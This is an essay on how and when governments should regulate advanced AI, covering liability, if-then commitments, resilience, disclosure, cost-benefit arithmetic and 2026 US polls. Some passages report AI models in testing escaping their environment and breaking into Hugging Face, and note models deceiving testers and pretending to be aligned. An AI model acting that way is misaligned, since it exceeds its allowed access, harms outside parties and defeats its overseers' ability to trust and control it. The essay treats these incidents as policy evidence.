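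Suppose the chance of this disaster is 1%, and extra safety work would eliminate that risk. The expected damage is 1% of $10 trillion, or $100 billion, so the work is worth doing for society at any price below that. But shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the safety work costs $30 billion, a company that cared only about its shareholders would skip it, even if it were certain to lose every lawsuit afterward.

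If an AI company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders lose no more from a $10 trillion disaster than from a $1 trillion one. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. Victims of the larger disaster would recover at most 10% of their losses, and probably much less, because most of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which would disappear after a catastrophe.

Real executives have other reasons to be careful. They could go to prison, and they and their families would have to live through the pandemic too. Liability is also a better deterrent against somewhat smaller disasters. The botnet that Amodei worries about might do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which a company worth $1 trillion could pay for in full.

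A start-up worth $2 billion could not pay damages that far exceeded its value. Liability therefore least deters the companies that Sacks and Thierer most want to protect from regulation. If such a start-up published the weights of a dangerous model, the model would still be available even if the company went bankrupt.

Governments can partly remedy this by requiring insurance, as Congress did for nuclear reactors under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, although no private insurer could cover $10 trillion. Another partial remedy, proposed by the law professor Gabriel Weil, is punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has money. But neither remedy fits the claim that existing law is enough, because requiring companies to buy insurance before releasing a model is an advance rule, and Weil's proposal would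 need courts or legislatures to change the law.

### What would change their minds

The incidents of 2026 fit the fifth premise, since everyone recovered from them. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun has "zero concerns" about them. He says the agents did what their developers had asked, in test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed", and calls such incidents "totally preventable".

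He may well be right about the cause, but a preventable problem is a reason for at least one rule. Cities have fire codes because some owners don't prevent the fires they could. Lawmakers don't need to know what AGI will look like to require a secure test environment.

Anyone who argues for waiting should be able to say what they are waiting for. In 2023, LeCun said that debating existential risk is premature until someone has a design for a system that can rival a cat at learning. That is a concrete test, but it measures the wrong ability, because a model can be very good at hacking and still learn about the physical world much more slowly than a cat.

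Thierer's condition for acting early is a "concrete, near-term threat", according to R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*. Somebody has to decide which threats qualify. Sacks said in June that Anthropic's Mythos was "at the level of a cyber weapon", which sounds both concrete and near-term. In the same interview, reported in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he said he was "open to evidence" but saw very little evidence that AI was an imminent catastrophe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face the following month, and in September Sacks said "this is becoming a panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The break-in may not have met his standard, but nobody can check because he didn't say what evidence would be enough.

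Kahn reports that Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture in August. Sacks made the same charge against Amodei's November plan. Jensen Huang of Nvidia didn't change his position either. At a San Francisco conference in September, he advised, "Run as fast as you can," according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

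LeCun has changed his mind a little about what the models can do. In 2023 he said they were incapable of planning or "real reasoning". In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in Belshaw's *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he conceded that they are smart at coding and mathematics and can invent new things in those fields "a little bit". OpenAI's fluid-flow proof suggests that this is an understatement. His view of the risks has not changed. He told the UN audience that the dangers are "very widely overstated" and compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century.

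OpenAI changed its position, at least publicly. Five months after the company backed the Illinois liability bill, Sam Altman said it would be "insane" not to have governments put guardrails around the technology.

The Trump administration has increased its oversight of AI models, but its stated opposition to new rules has changed less. After months of dismissing the risks, it set up a voluntary review and forced two models offline in June. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that by July the administration was considering a watchdog for top models. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed one modeled on FINRA. In September and October, officials again said publicly that existing liability law was better than new rules, but the government kept its review of unreleased models and added a safety accord with six companies.

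## The case for conditional rules and resilience

Some people accept that nobody can write detailed rules for a system that doesn't exist yet, but they still want governments to prepare now. They would impose binding rules on developers later, or only when a specified warning sign appears. Many also want to make hospitals, power grids and laboratories harder to attack, because that would help no matter what AI turns out to be able to do.

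*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes a cautious version of this case. It recommends that the federal government get better at spotting new dangers, changing policy quickly and containing incidents. It also recommends drafting a plan for mandatory testing in case companies' voluntary cooperation proves inadequate. Such a plan requires few resources and could save months. But what counts as "inadequate" is a matter of opinion, and officials could spend those months arguing about it. A conditional rule is meant to prevent this by defining in advance when testing becomes mandatory.

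### The four parts of a conditional rule

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. A company can adopt this as a promise, or a government can make it law.

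Karnofsky's main example is advice on chemical and biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make one, and a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase that number. A rule against this would have four parts:

1. **The ability.** The rule applies to a model that could give someone without relevant expertise a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and using a catastrophic weapon. This describes what the model can do and not how it works, so a new design doesn't make the rule obsolete.
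2. **The test.** Nobody can let volunteers try to build a weapon. Testers can instead set them a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, let half of them use the model, and compare the results. A cheaper test asks the model questions that an expert could answer.
3. **The safeguard.** Before release, even determined users must reliably fail to get the advice out of the model, and its weights must be very hard to steal. A developer that can't manage both shouldn't release the model or even store it.
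4. **The checker.** Outside auditors confirm that the developer ran the tests properly and that the safeguards work. Karnofsky thinks regulation should eventually back them up.

Suppose a regulator requires the safeguards once a model doubles the volunteers' success rate. Without the model, 5 out of 100 volunteers finish the task. With it, 7 out of 100 do, so the developer can release the model without special safeguards. With groups this small, a difference of two people could easily be luck, so in practice the regulator would have to specify how much uncertainty to tolerate. A year later, 20 out of 100 succeed with the next model, so the safeguards are required. An outside team spends a month trying to get dangerous advice from the model and succeeds in the second week. The developer fixes the flaw, a second attempt fails, an auditor approves the security of the weights, and the developer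 releases the model two months late.

The regulator in this example acts before anyone has shown that the model could help build a real weapon. Karnofsky recommends such a buffer because the practical tests are easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't advise a terrorist, but one that passes may or may not be able to.

Conditional rules appeal mainly because people who disagree about when AGI will arrive can support the same rule. Someone who thinks a dangerous model is 30 years away expects developers to pay only for some tests until then, while someone who predicts one next year expects the safeguards to take effect at that point.

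Conditional rules don't suit every risk. As Karnofsky says, harms that build up through many small incidents may have no single moment when a rule could start to apply. Rules also can't cover an ability that nobody has thought to worry about.

The White House's June 2026 order has only the first two parts of a conditional rule, an ability (hacking) and a test for it. It does not require any safeguard when a model reaches the threshold.

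### What companies did at their own thresholds

Karnofsky expected companies to try conditional rules before governments did. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks of this kind. OpenAI's framework barred the company from releasing a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, or from continuing to develop one that still posed a "critical" risk. Google DeepMind's framework listed the dangerous abilities but let the company choose the safeguards case by case.

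People who want early rules object that models will cross the thresholds before the safeguards are ready. With biological weapons, Anthropic and OpenAI did roughly what they had promised. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for them. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Neither company had proof that its model had crossed the threshold. About a week before the Opus 4 release, though, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders.

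Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards weren't ready, but it replaced that policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports two of the company's reasons. The first is that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less responsible ones. The second is that the old policy had given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

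Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, led the rewrite. In his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says the original policies were supposed to be "forcing functions", meaning that a company would work hard on its safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing a published standard, even if the promise wasn't ironclad. Some outsiders had understood the policy differently. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalled Anthropic employees calling it an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky now considers the strategy of specific commitments a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

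So the companies kept promises that required some engineering work, but Anthropic dropped the one that might have made it fall behind its competitors. This is good evidence against relying on voluntary conditions, but weaker evidence against putting conditions into law, because a law would bind Anthropic's competitors too. A law might make companies' tests of their own models less reliable, though, because a company that faces a legal order to stop has even more reason to find that its model falls just short of the threshold. Somebody else should therefore run the test.

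A law can also delay a product's release by default until its safeguards are ready, so that the public isn't exposed if they are late. This works for dangers that begin at release, but it wouldn't have stopped the models that broke into Hugging Face in July, which were still in testing. To cover such cases, a rule would have to require tests during training and safeguards before a company uses a model internally.

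*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, another LessWrong post, raises a more basic doubt. It argues that people writing conditions in 2020 would have called for a pause once AI seemed to deceive people or pretend to be aligned. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. One could answer that these would have been bad conditions, since the first models that deceived their testers were too weak to do much harm. But people could say the same of almost any vague condition once a model has met it, which is a good reason to write down the test and the passing score beforehand.

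### Why institutions might set the pace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor ask how quickly better AI changes anything outside the laboratory. They compare AI to electricity and the internet. They call these technologies "normal" even though they transformed society, because the transformation took decades.

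A better AI method has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and organizations learn to use the product. Learning to use it is usually slow. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factories gained much from it only when their owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and retrained the workers. The essay cites a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours.

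Some of the essay's claims look weaker now. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so at least one industry has changed much faster than factories did. The essay also said the risks came mainly from deploying AI, not developing it, and expected organizations to give a system important work only after it had proved reliable at lesser tasks. But the models that attacked Hugging Face got out of a test, before anyone had given them such work.

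Attackers are another exception. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers aren't slowed by organizational adoption. A hospital may need two years to approve a new AI tool, while a gang that wants to hack the hospital can start using a model the day it comes out.

In November 2026, the two joined the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani to restate the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and with people who want to protect existing institutions from any disruption. If AI finds promising drugs much faster,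 for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they would ask how regulators could make trials quicker.

If this argument is right, governments would have more time to adapt the economy than many AI executives predict. They would have much less time to prepare for attacks, which resilience measures are meant to address.

### Defenses that help whatever arrives

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defense against AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, so they look for policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if their own view of AI is wrong.

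Computer security offers the clearest examples. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often can't defend themselves well. They would also pay people who find and report flaws in such systems. As a precedent, they cite automated bug-finding programs, which have long searched code on a scale no person could match. Criminals could download these programs, but software makers had better access to their own code and used the programs to repair it. Even so, in the early days of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

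Using AI for defense can also create new weak points. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the resulting risks.

For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking access to dangerous materials, and having trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. These measures would hinder a terrorist whether they learned from a textbook or a model. They would also help if a developer's safeguards failed or the model came from a country that ignored American rules.

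Other measures would prepare governments and businesses for the aftermath. CNAS recommends regular exercises in which officials and AI companies rehearse an incident, and a formal review after each real one. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the federal government make insurers put a price on severe but hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This would at least show which losses nobody can cover. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, 2025) offers a way to assess how vulnerable and how resilient a country is to advanced AI, since tests of a model alone don't show how much damage it could do there.

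The weakness of resilience is that it requires competent government. The Commerce Department took two models offline with one letter, but securing about 6,000 American hospitals would take money from Congress, cooperation between agencies and years of dull work. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the federal government isn't known for doing this well, and that its record on resilience so far is underwhelming. They argue that it needs to improve because restrictions on models will help for only a few months before others catch up.

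Some resilience measures suit one view of AI better than another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend encouraging competition and the release of open models so that society doesn't depend on a few companies, but they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with supporters of stricter conditional rules about open models. If a model could help a novice build a biological weapon, Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding its developer to publish the weights, because users could remove the safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor generally reject limiting who can obtain powerful AI, but they think that testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

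A temporary hold might therefore satisfy both sides in some cases. If a model is very good at finding software flaws, three months could be enough to fix the worst of them before the model is published. Three months would achieve much less against biological weapons unless governments used the time to put DNA screening in place.

### Disclosure first

Bommasani and a large group of other academics have argued since 2025 that AI policy should begin by producing better evidence. They want developers to test models with outside help before release, publish more about their safety practices, and report harms after release. Companies currently keep much of this information to themselves. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers, and most did poorly at explaining how they reduce risks.

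These academics also want legal protection for outside researchers. To find out whether a chatbot will help a criminal, a researcher has to try to get around its safeguards, which usually breaks the company's terms of service. The company could ban or sue the researcher. A "safe harbor" would protect researchers who follow agreed rules and responsibly report what they find.

Policymakers can require evidence before they regulate without waiting for people to be harmed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, counts well-founded predictions as evidence alongside harms that have already happened. California's SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, largely follows this approach.

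Disclosure makes conditional rules workable, because a regulator can't apply a threshold to a model it knows nothing about. It also imposes a small enough burden that Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose licensing, support it. But a company could publish an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Disclosure would prevent the release only if the publicity frightened the company's customers or investors, or if another law allowed someone to intervene.

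### Advance rules under another name?

Opponents of early regulation can object that a conditional rule is still a rule made in advance, and that developers would have to pay for testing from the first day. Officials could also set the threshold so low that every new model crossed it, which would amount to licensing.

Conditional rules don't require policymakers to predict when a dangerous ability will appear or what kind of machine will have it. If the ability never appears, the costly duties never take effect. A badly drafted conditional rule could still be as burdensome as any other.

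Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more "extraordinary", and so harder to justify, if it acts on anticipated harm, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses the normal process of government. The June export letter did all three. A conditional law would still act on anticipated harm, though with a test result to support it, and would still restrict developers because of what criminals might do. But Congress would have debated it, and companies would know the threshold in advance.

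Some people who asked for evidence have come close to the idea of conditional rules. In 2024, several prominent academics proposed a blueprint that would match possible findings about AI to policy responses. Transformer noted its "striking resemblance" to if-then commitments. Disaster agencies often use similar rules, such as ordering an evacuation when a river is about to pass a set level.

Thierer makes an exception for near-term threats and Sacks is open to evidence, but each position is only part of a conditional rule. To complete the rule, Thierer and Sacks would have to name a test result and say what the government should do once a model reaches it.

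## Where the positions part, worked through with numbers

People who want early rules, a halt, patience or preparation could all accept the same arithmetic and still disagree, because they would put different numbers into it. Five quantities cover most of the dispute:

- p is the chance that AI causes grave harm if nobody makes rules.
- L is the size of that harm.
- C is what a rule costs, including the benefits it delays.
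- q is the share of the harm that a rule prevents.
- r is the chance that, if the harm is coming, a warning comes first and a working rule follows in time.

Nobody has measured any of the five, so the figures below are illustrative. They still help identify which disagreements would change a decision.

### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

A government that adopts a rule today pays C whatever happens. With probability p the harm would have come, and the rule leaves a share 1 − q of it. The expected cost of acting early is therefore:

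C + p(1 − q)L

A government that waits pays nothing unless the harm is on its way. If it is, there is a chance r that a rule arrives in time, and the country then pays C plus the remaining (1 − q)L. Otherwise it suffers all of L. The average of the two outcomes is r[C + (1 − q)L] + (1 − r)L, which simplifies to rC + (1 − rq)L. Multiplying by p gives the expected cost of waiting:

p[rC + (1 − rq)L]

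If lawmakers could pass the same rule now or later, acting early would be better roughly when C is less than p(1 − r)qL, meaning that the rule costs less than the harm it would prevent in the cases where waiting fails. If warnings always came and governments always heeded them, r would be 1 and there would be no reason to act early.

Lawmakers who wait will probably also write a better rule, because they will know more about the problem. In this example, the early rule therefore prevents 40% of the harm and the late rule prevents 80%.

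### Four policies at three levels of risk

Let L be 1,000, where each unit is $10 billion, so the harm is a $10 trillion disaster, on the scale of a pandemic. Either rule costs 10. A government that waits has a 20% chance of acting in time, but spending 2 now on testers, legal powers and plans raises that chance to 50%. A halt costs 40 and prevents 95% of the harm.

| Policy | Expected cost | p = 0.005 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.10 |
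|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (C = 10, q = 0.8, r = 0.2) | 842p | **4.2** | 42.1 | 84.2 |
| Prepare, then use the late rule (r = 0.5) | 2 + 605p | 5.0 | **32.3** | 62.5 |
| Prepare, but r stays at 0.2 | 2 + 842p | 6.2 | 44.1 | 86.2 |
| Early rule (C = 10, q = 0.4) | 10 + 600p | 13.0 | 40.0 | 70.0 |
| Halt (C = 40, q = 0.95) | 40 + 50p | 40.3 | 42.5 | **45.0** |

Waiting has the lowest expected loss if the chance of disaster is below about 0.8%, preparation if it is between there and 6.8%, and a halt if it is higher. If preparation fails to raise r, the early rule has the lowest expected loss at 5%.

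Without a preparation option, waiting would be the best choice if the chance of disaster were below 4.1%, and the early rule would be best only between 4.1% and 5.5%. The early rule, which is the policy most legislatures are debating, has such a narrow range mainly because the halt is assumed to cost only $400 billion. If Amodei is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, a long halt would cost far more. At a cost of 200, or $2 trillion, it would beat preparation only if the chance of disaster were above about 36%. So two people who agree about the danger can still disagree about a halt because they expect different benefits from AI.

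Preparation does well because the better rule prevents 80% of the harm, so a government with an even chance of passing it in time prevents 40% on average. That is as much as the weaker rule prevents if passed today, and the government that prepares seldom has to pay for a rule. At p = 0.05, spending on preparation pays for itself if it raises r from 0.20 to about 0.25, and beats the early rule if it raises r to about 0.30. These increases are modest, but the spending might not achieve them if, for example, it funds an office whose good reports nobody acts on.

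Winter and Bullock argue that building governance capacity now is justified for optimists and pessimists alike. That is nearly true on these figures. An optimist who puts the chance at 0.5% would lose less than one unit by preparing needlessly. But a pessimist who puts it at 10% would lose 17.5 units by preparing when a halt was available, so preparation is a poor substitute for a halt in the pessimist's case.

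### What the model leaves out

The formulas leave out the possibility that a government acts on a false alarm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it adopts the late rule when no disaster is coming. At p = 0.05, this adds about 1 to the cost of waiting or preparing, and preparing still has the lowest cost. If the government responded to every alarm with a halt, false alarms would add almost 4. They may do more damage by making officials ignore the next warning, which would lower r.

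The model also assumes that an early rule is fixed, although lawmakers can amend it. Suppose a government adopts the weak rule, also pays for preparation, and spends another 10 on the better rule if a warning comes in time. This costs 12 + 405p. It ties with preparation alone at p = 0.05 and beats every policy in the table when p is between 0.05 and about 0.08. This result depends on the early rule not hindering the later one. Thierer expects early rules to become hard to change, and if he is right, r would fall and the combination would lose its advantage.

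Disagreement over L matters as much as disagreement over p. If L is ten times larger, the thresholds for p fall to about a tenth. Of two people who both put the chance of disaster at 1%, the one who estimates $10 trillion in damage would prepare, and the one who estimates $100 trillion would halt. For human extinction, L also depends on how much one values people not yet born, which no experiment will settle.

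Finally, p may depend on the policy. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), models firms that choose between speed and safety. If the market is large enough, the firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A rule that changed those incentives could lower p for the whole industry, but a rule that slowed only the careful companies might raise it.

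Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can estimate p. But a skeptic can still use the formulas to work out what value of p their own choice assumes. On these figures, someone who prefers waiting to the early rule is assuming that the chance of disaster is below 4.1%. Judging whether the evidence supports that assumption is easier than estimating p from nothing.

### Choices that nobody can undo

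Economists have studied a similar problem. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a developer could build on now or later but could never restore. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

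Suppose a road is worth 100, and the forest in its path will turn out to be worth either 40 or 140, with equal chances. The forest's average value is 90, so a planner who uses the average builds the road and expects to gain 10. A planner who waits to learn the true value builds only if it is 40, which brings a gain of 60 half the time, or 30 on average. Even if the delay reduces that average by 10, waiting is worth 20, and the extra 10 over building now is the value of keeping the option open.

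Publishing a model's weights is as final as cutting down the forest, so r is close to zero for harms the copies cause. With r at zero, the early rule in the table beats waiting once p reaches 2.5%, rather than 4.1%. A release on the company's own servers is more like a road the planner can remove, so the argument for delay is much weaker.

The argument can also favor waiting to regulate, if a rule's effects can't be undone. A law that drove developers abroad might do lasting damage even after its repeal. Regulating and releasing a model can both remove future options, so it matters which removes more. Releasing a model whose weights anyone can download plainly removes more options than passing a rule with an expiry date.

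The value of waiting also depends on how fast people learn compared with how fast the danger grows. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) makes this comparison for climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly. Slow learning and a high risk of suddenly crossing a climate tipping point favor early action. AI changes much faster than the climate, so people would have to learn very quickly for the same argument to support waiting.

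### How long to wait before adopting AI

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply the idea of irreversible choices to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, every sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some sectors cannot switch back. Society can learn whether the technology is disastrous only as time passes, and each year without a disaster slightly lowers the estimated risk.

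The example starts with a 20% chance that a disaster will occur, on average after 20 years. If it does, annual damage in a sector that uses the technology is one to five times the sector's output, and half of those sectors cannot stop using the technology. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the 20% to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. The best plan is to adopt slowly at first, starting with the sectors where the damage would be smallest. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%.

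Acemoglu and Lensman find that a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth means more harm when it fails. Most of the technology's benefits also lie far in the future, so a short delay loses less. The result reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output.

In this model, companies would adopt too fast because they bear only part of the damage. That supports some regulation, but the 40- and 60-year figures are not reliable advice about AGI, because the mathematics works only if the technology grows more slowly than the discount rate. That rate is 4% in the example, and many people expect AGI to bring much faster growth. Acemoglu and Lensman also concede that faster adoption could be best if rules can prevent misuse.

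### Learning by using AI

The recommendation to delay depends heavily on the assumption that people learn about the technology without using it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. In his two-period model, society can stop using AI in the second period if it proves harmful and adoption is reversible.

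Suppose using AI everywhere brings benefits of 10 per period, but there is a 40% chance that it is harmful and also does 30 in damage per period. Using it in the first period then loses 2 on average (10 minus 40% of 30), but reveals whether it is harmful, so society can stop if it is. There is a 60% chance that AI is safe and society gains 10 in the second period, which is worth 6 on average. The average gain over both periods is 4, so society should adopt AI quickly even though it expects to lose at first.

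If society cannot reverse the adoption, it also has a 40% chance of a net loss of 20 in the second period. The same plan then loses 4 on average, so society should not start. With a 30% chance of harm, the best plan is to adopt AI in a bit more than half of its possible uses at first, and in the rest if no harm appears.

Gans probably has the better assumption for ordinary chatbots, because millions of users found problems that no laboratory would have, and companies could fix most of them. The assumption is much less attractive for AGI-level systems, because the harm that developers learn from might be the one that L represents. Testing before release lets them learn without that exposure, provided that the models stay contained during the tests.

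Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than the regulator does and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up the technology in each period, gives the best guarantee in the worst case. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. If a cautious company goes more slowly than the limit, society does at least as well.

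An adaptive speed limit is close to both a conditional rule and Amodei's idea of moderating the pace. The proof doesn't establish where the limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the six-month pause that some researchers proposed in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because continued scaling did little harm and people learned a great deal from it.

### How much risk is worth taking?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) leaves out learning and warnings, so r is zero. In its model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to use it.

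How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster, as many economists consider realistic, society should use AI for only 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year, society should stop at once in both cases.

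In a second version, society takes the extinction risk once, at the start. With the more cautious assumption about income, it should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% even for unlimited consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Medical progress is therefore a much better argument against a halt than economic growth.

These limits come from comparing the use of AI with never using it. A halt of a few years gives up much less, so a smaller risk could justify it. Jones also notes that safety research might lower the risk during a delay, an effect the model doesn't include.

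In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) addresses that omission. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. The best level of spending depends on the product of three factors, which closely resemble p, L and q: the size of the risk, the value of life, and how much the risk falls when spending rises. In most of the cases Jones tried, spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States) was worthwhile, even without counting future generations. In most of the exceptions, the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

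How much a halt prevents depends on what researchers do with the time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models, and safety research. The regulator promises that the risk of catastrophe will stay below roughly 1% a month and that no milestone will arrive more than a year late. Without new safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times that limit. Safety research must therefore halve the risk almost six times, which would take at least 17 months even with all the computing power. The regulator has 30 months, because development takes 18 months at full speed and may be delayed by up to 12.

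No policy can keep both promises unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. In the favorable case, doing safety research first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. That is a q of roughly 0.9, close to the 0.95 in the table, but nobody knows how productive safety research is.

### Which evidence bears on which quantity

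| Quantity | Evidence that could change it |
|---|---|
| p | Tests of dangerous abilities, the break-ins of 2026, forecasts |
| L | Damage estimates for pandemics and large cyberattacks, views about future generations |
| C | Compliance costs, delayed cures, gains by rivals |
| q | How well earlier technology rules worked and how quickly they aged, progress in safety research |
| r | What officials know, what governments can do, how they treated earlier warnings |

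Estimates of p differ widely. The 75% in Gan's example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 75%, a halt would be better than preparation even if the halt cost more than $4 trillion. More tests and incidents may narrow this range, but probably not soon.

Evidence about r is easier to get now, because it concerns governments and voters instead of machines that don't exist yet. Opinion polls are also indirect evidence, since public support for rules makes timely action more likely if politicians expect to lose votes by ignoring it.

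## What the public says it wants

Large majorities of Americans say AI is developing too fast and want more regulation, regardless of who funds the poll or how the pollster words the question. Support for some kind of rules usually falls between 59% and 91%. Support for a halt ranges from 21% to 82%, depending mostly on which other policies people can choose.

These figures measure preferences only. Respondents may know little about AI, or care more about grocery prices when they vote.

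### Pace and regulation

On September 30, 2026, about two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 91% of Americans think it is important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. When the question included a tradeoff, 86% still said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% said they should not.

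The poll also asked respondents to choose among four options for what American AI companies should do. Slowing down was the choice of 47%, while 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or had no opinion. CBS News, in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), similarly concluded from its own September poll that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

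Other pollsters asked simpler questions. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) use randomly recruited panels, which makes them more reliable than polls of volunteers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes from a progressive polling group, but its result is close to Annenberg's.

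| Pollster | Dates and sample (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19, 1,320 adults | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 8% too much |
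| Pew Research Center | June 22–28, 3,488 adults | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% equally both |
| Navigator Research | Early October | Do you want more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

In January, Fox News found that 6 in 10 registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, while only 6% said it was moving too slowly. In an Economist/YouGov poll, 71% thought AI was developing too fast, according to TechRadar's *Most Americans think the pace of AI development is moving too fast*.

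Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats, but most Republicans also want more regulation. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports that 43% of people who expect AI to have a very positive effect on the country say the same.

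Most of the rise in concern happened several years ago. In Pew's series, the share of people more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming widely known, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The break-ins of July 2026 don't seem to have changed people's general expectations much. In September, 53% told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

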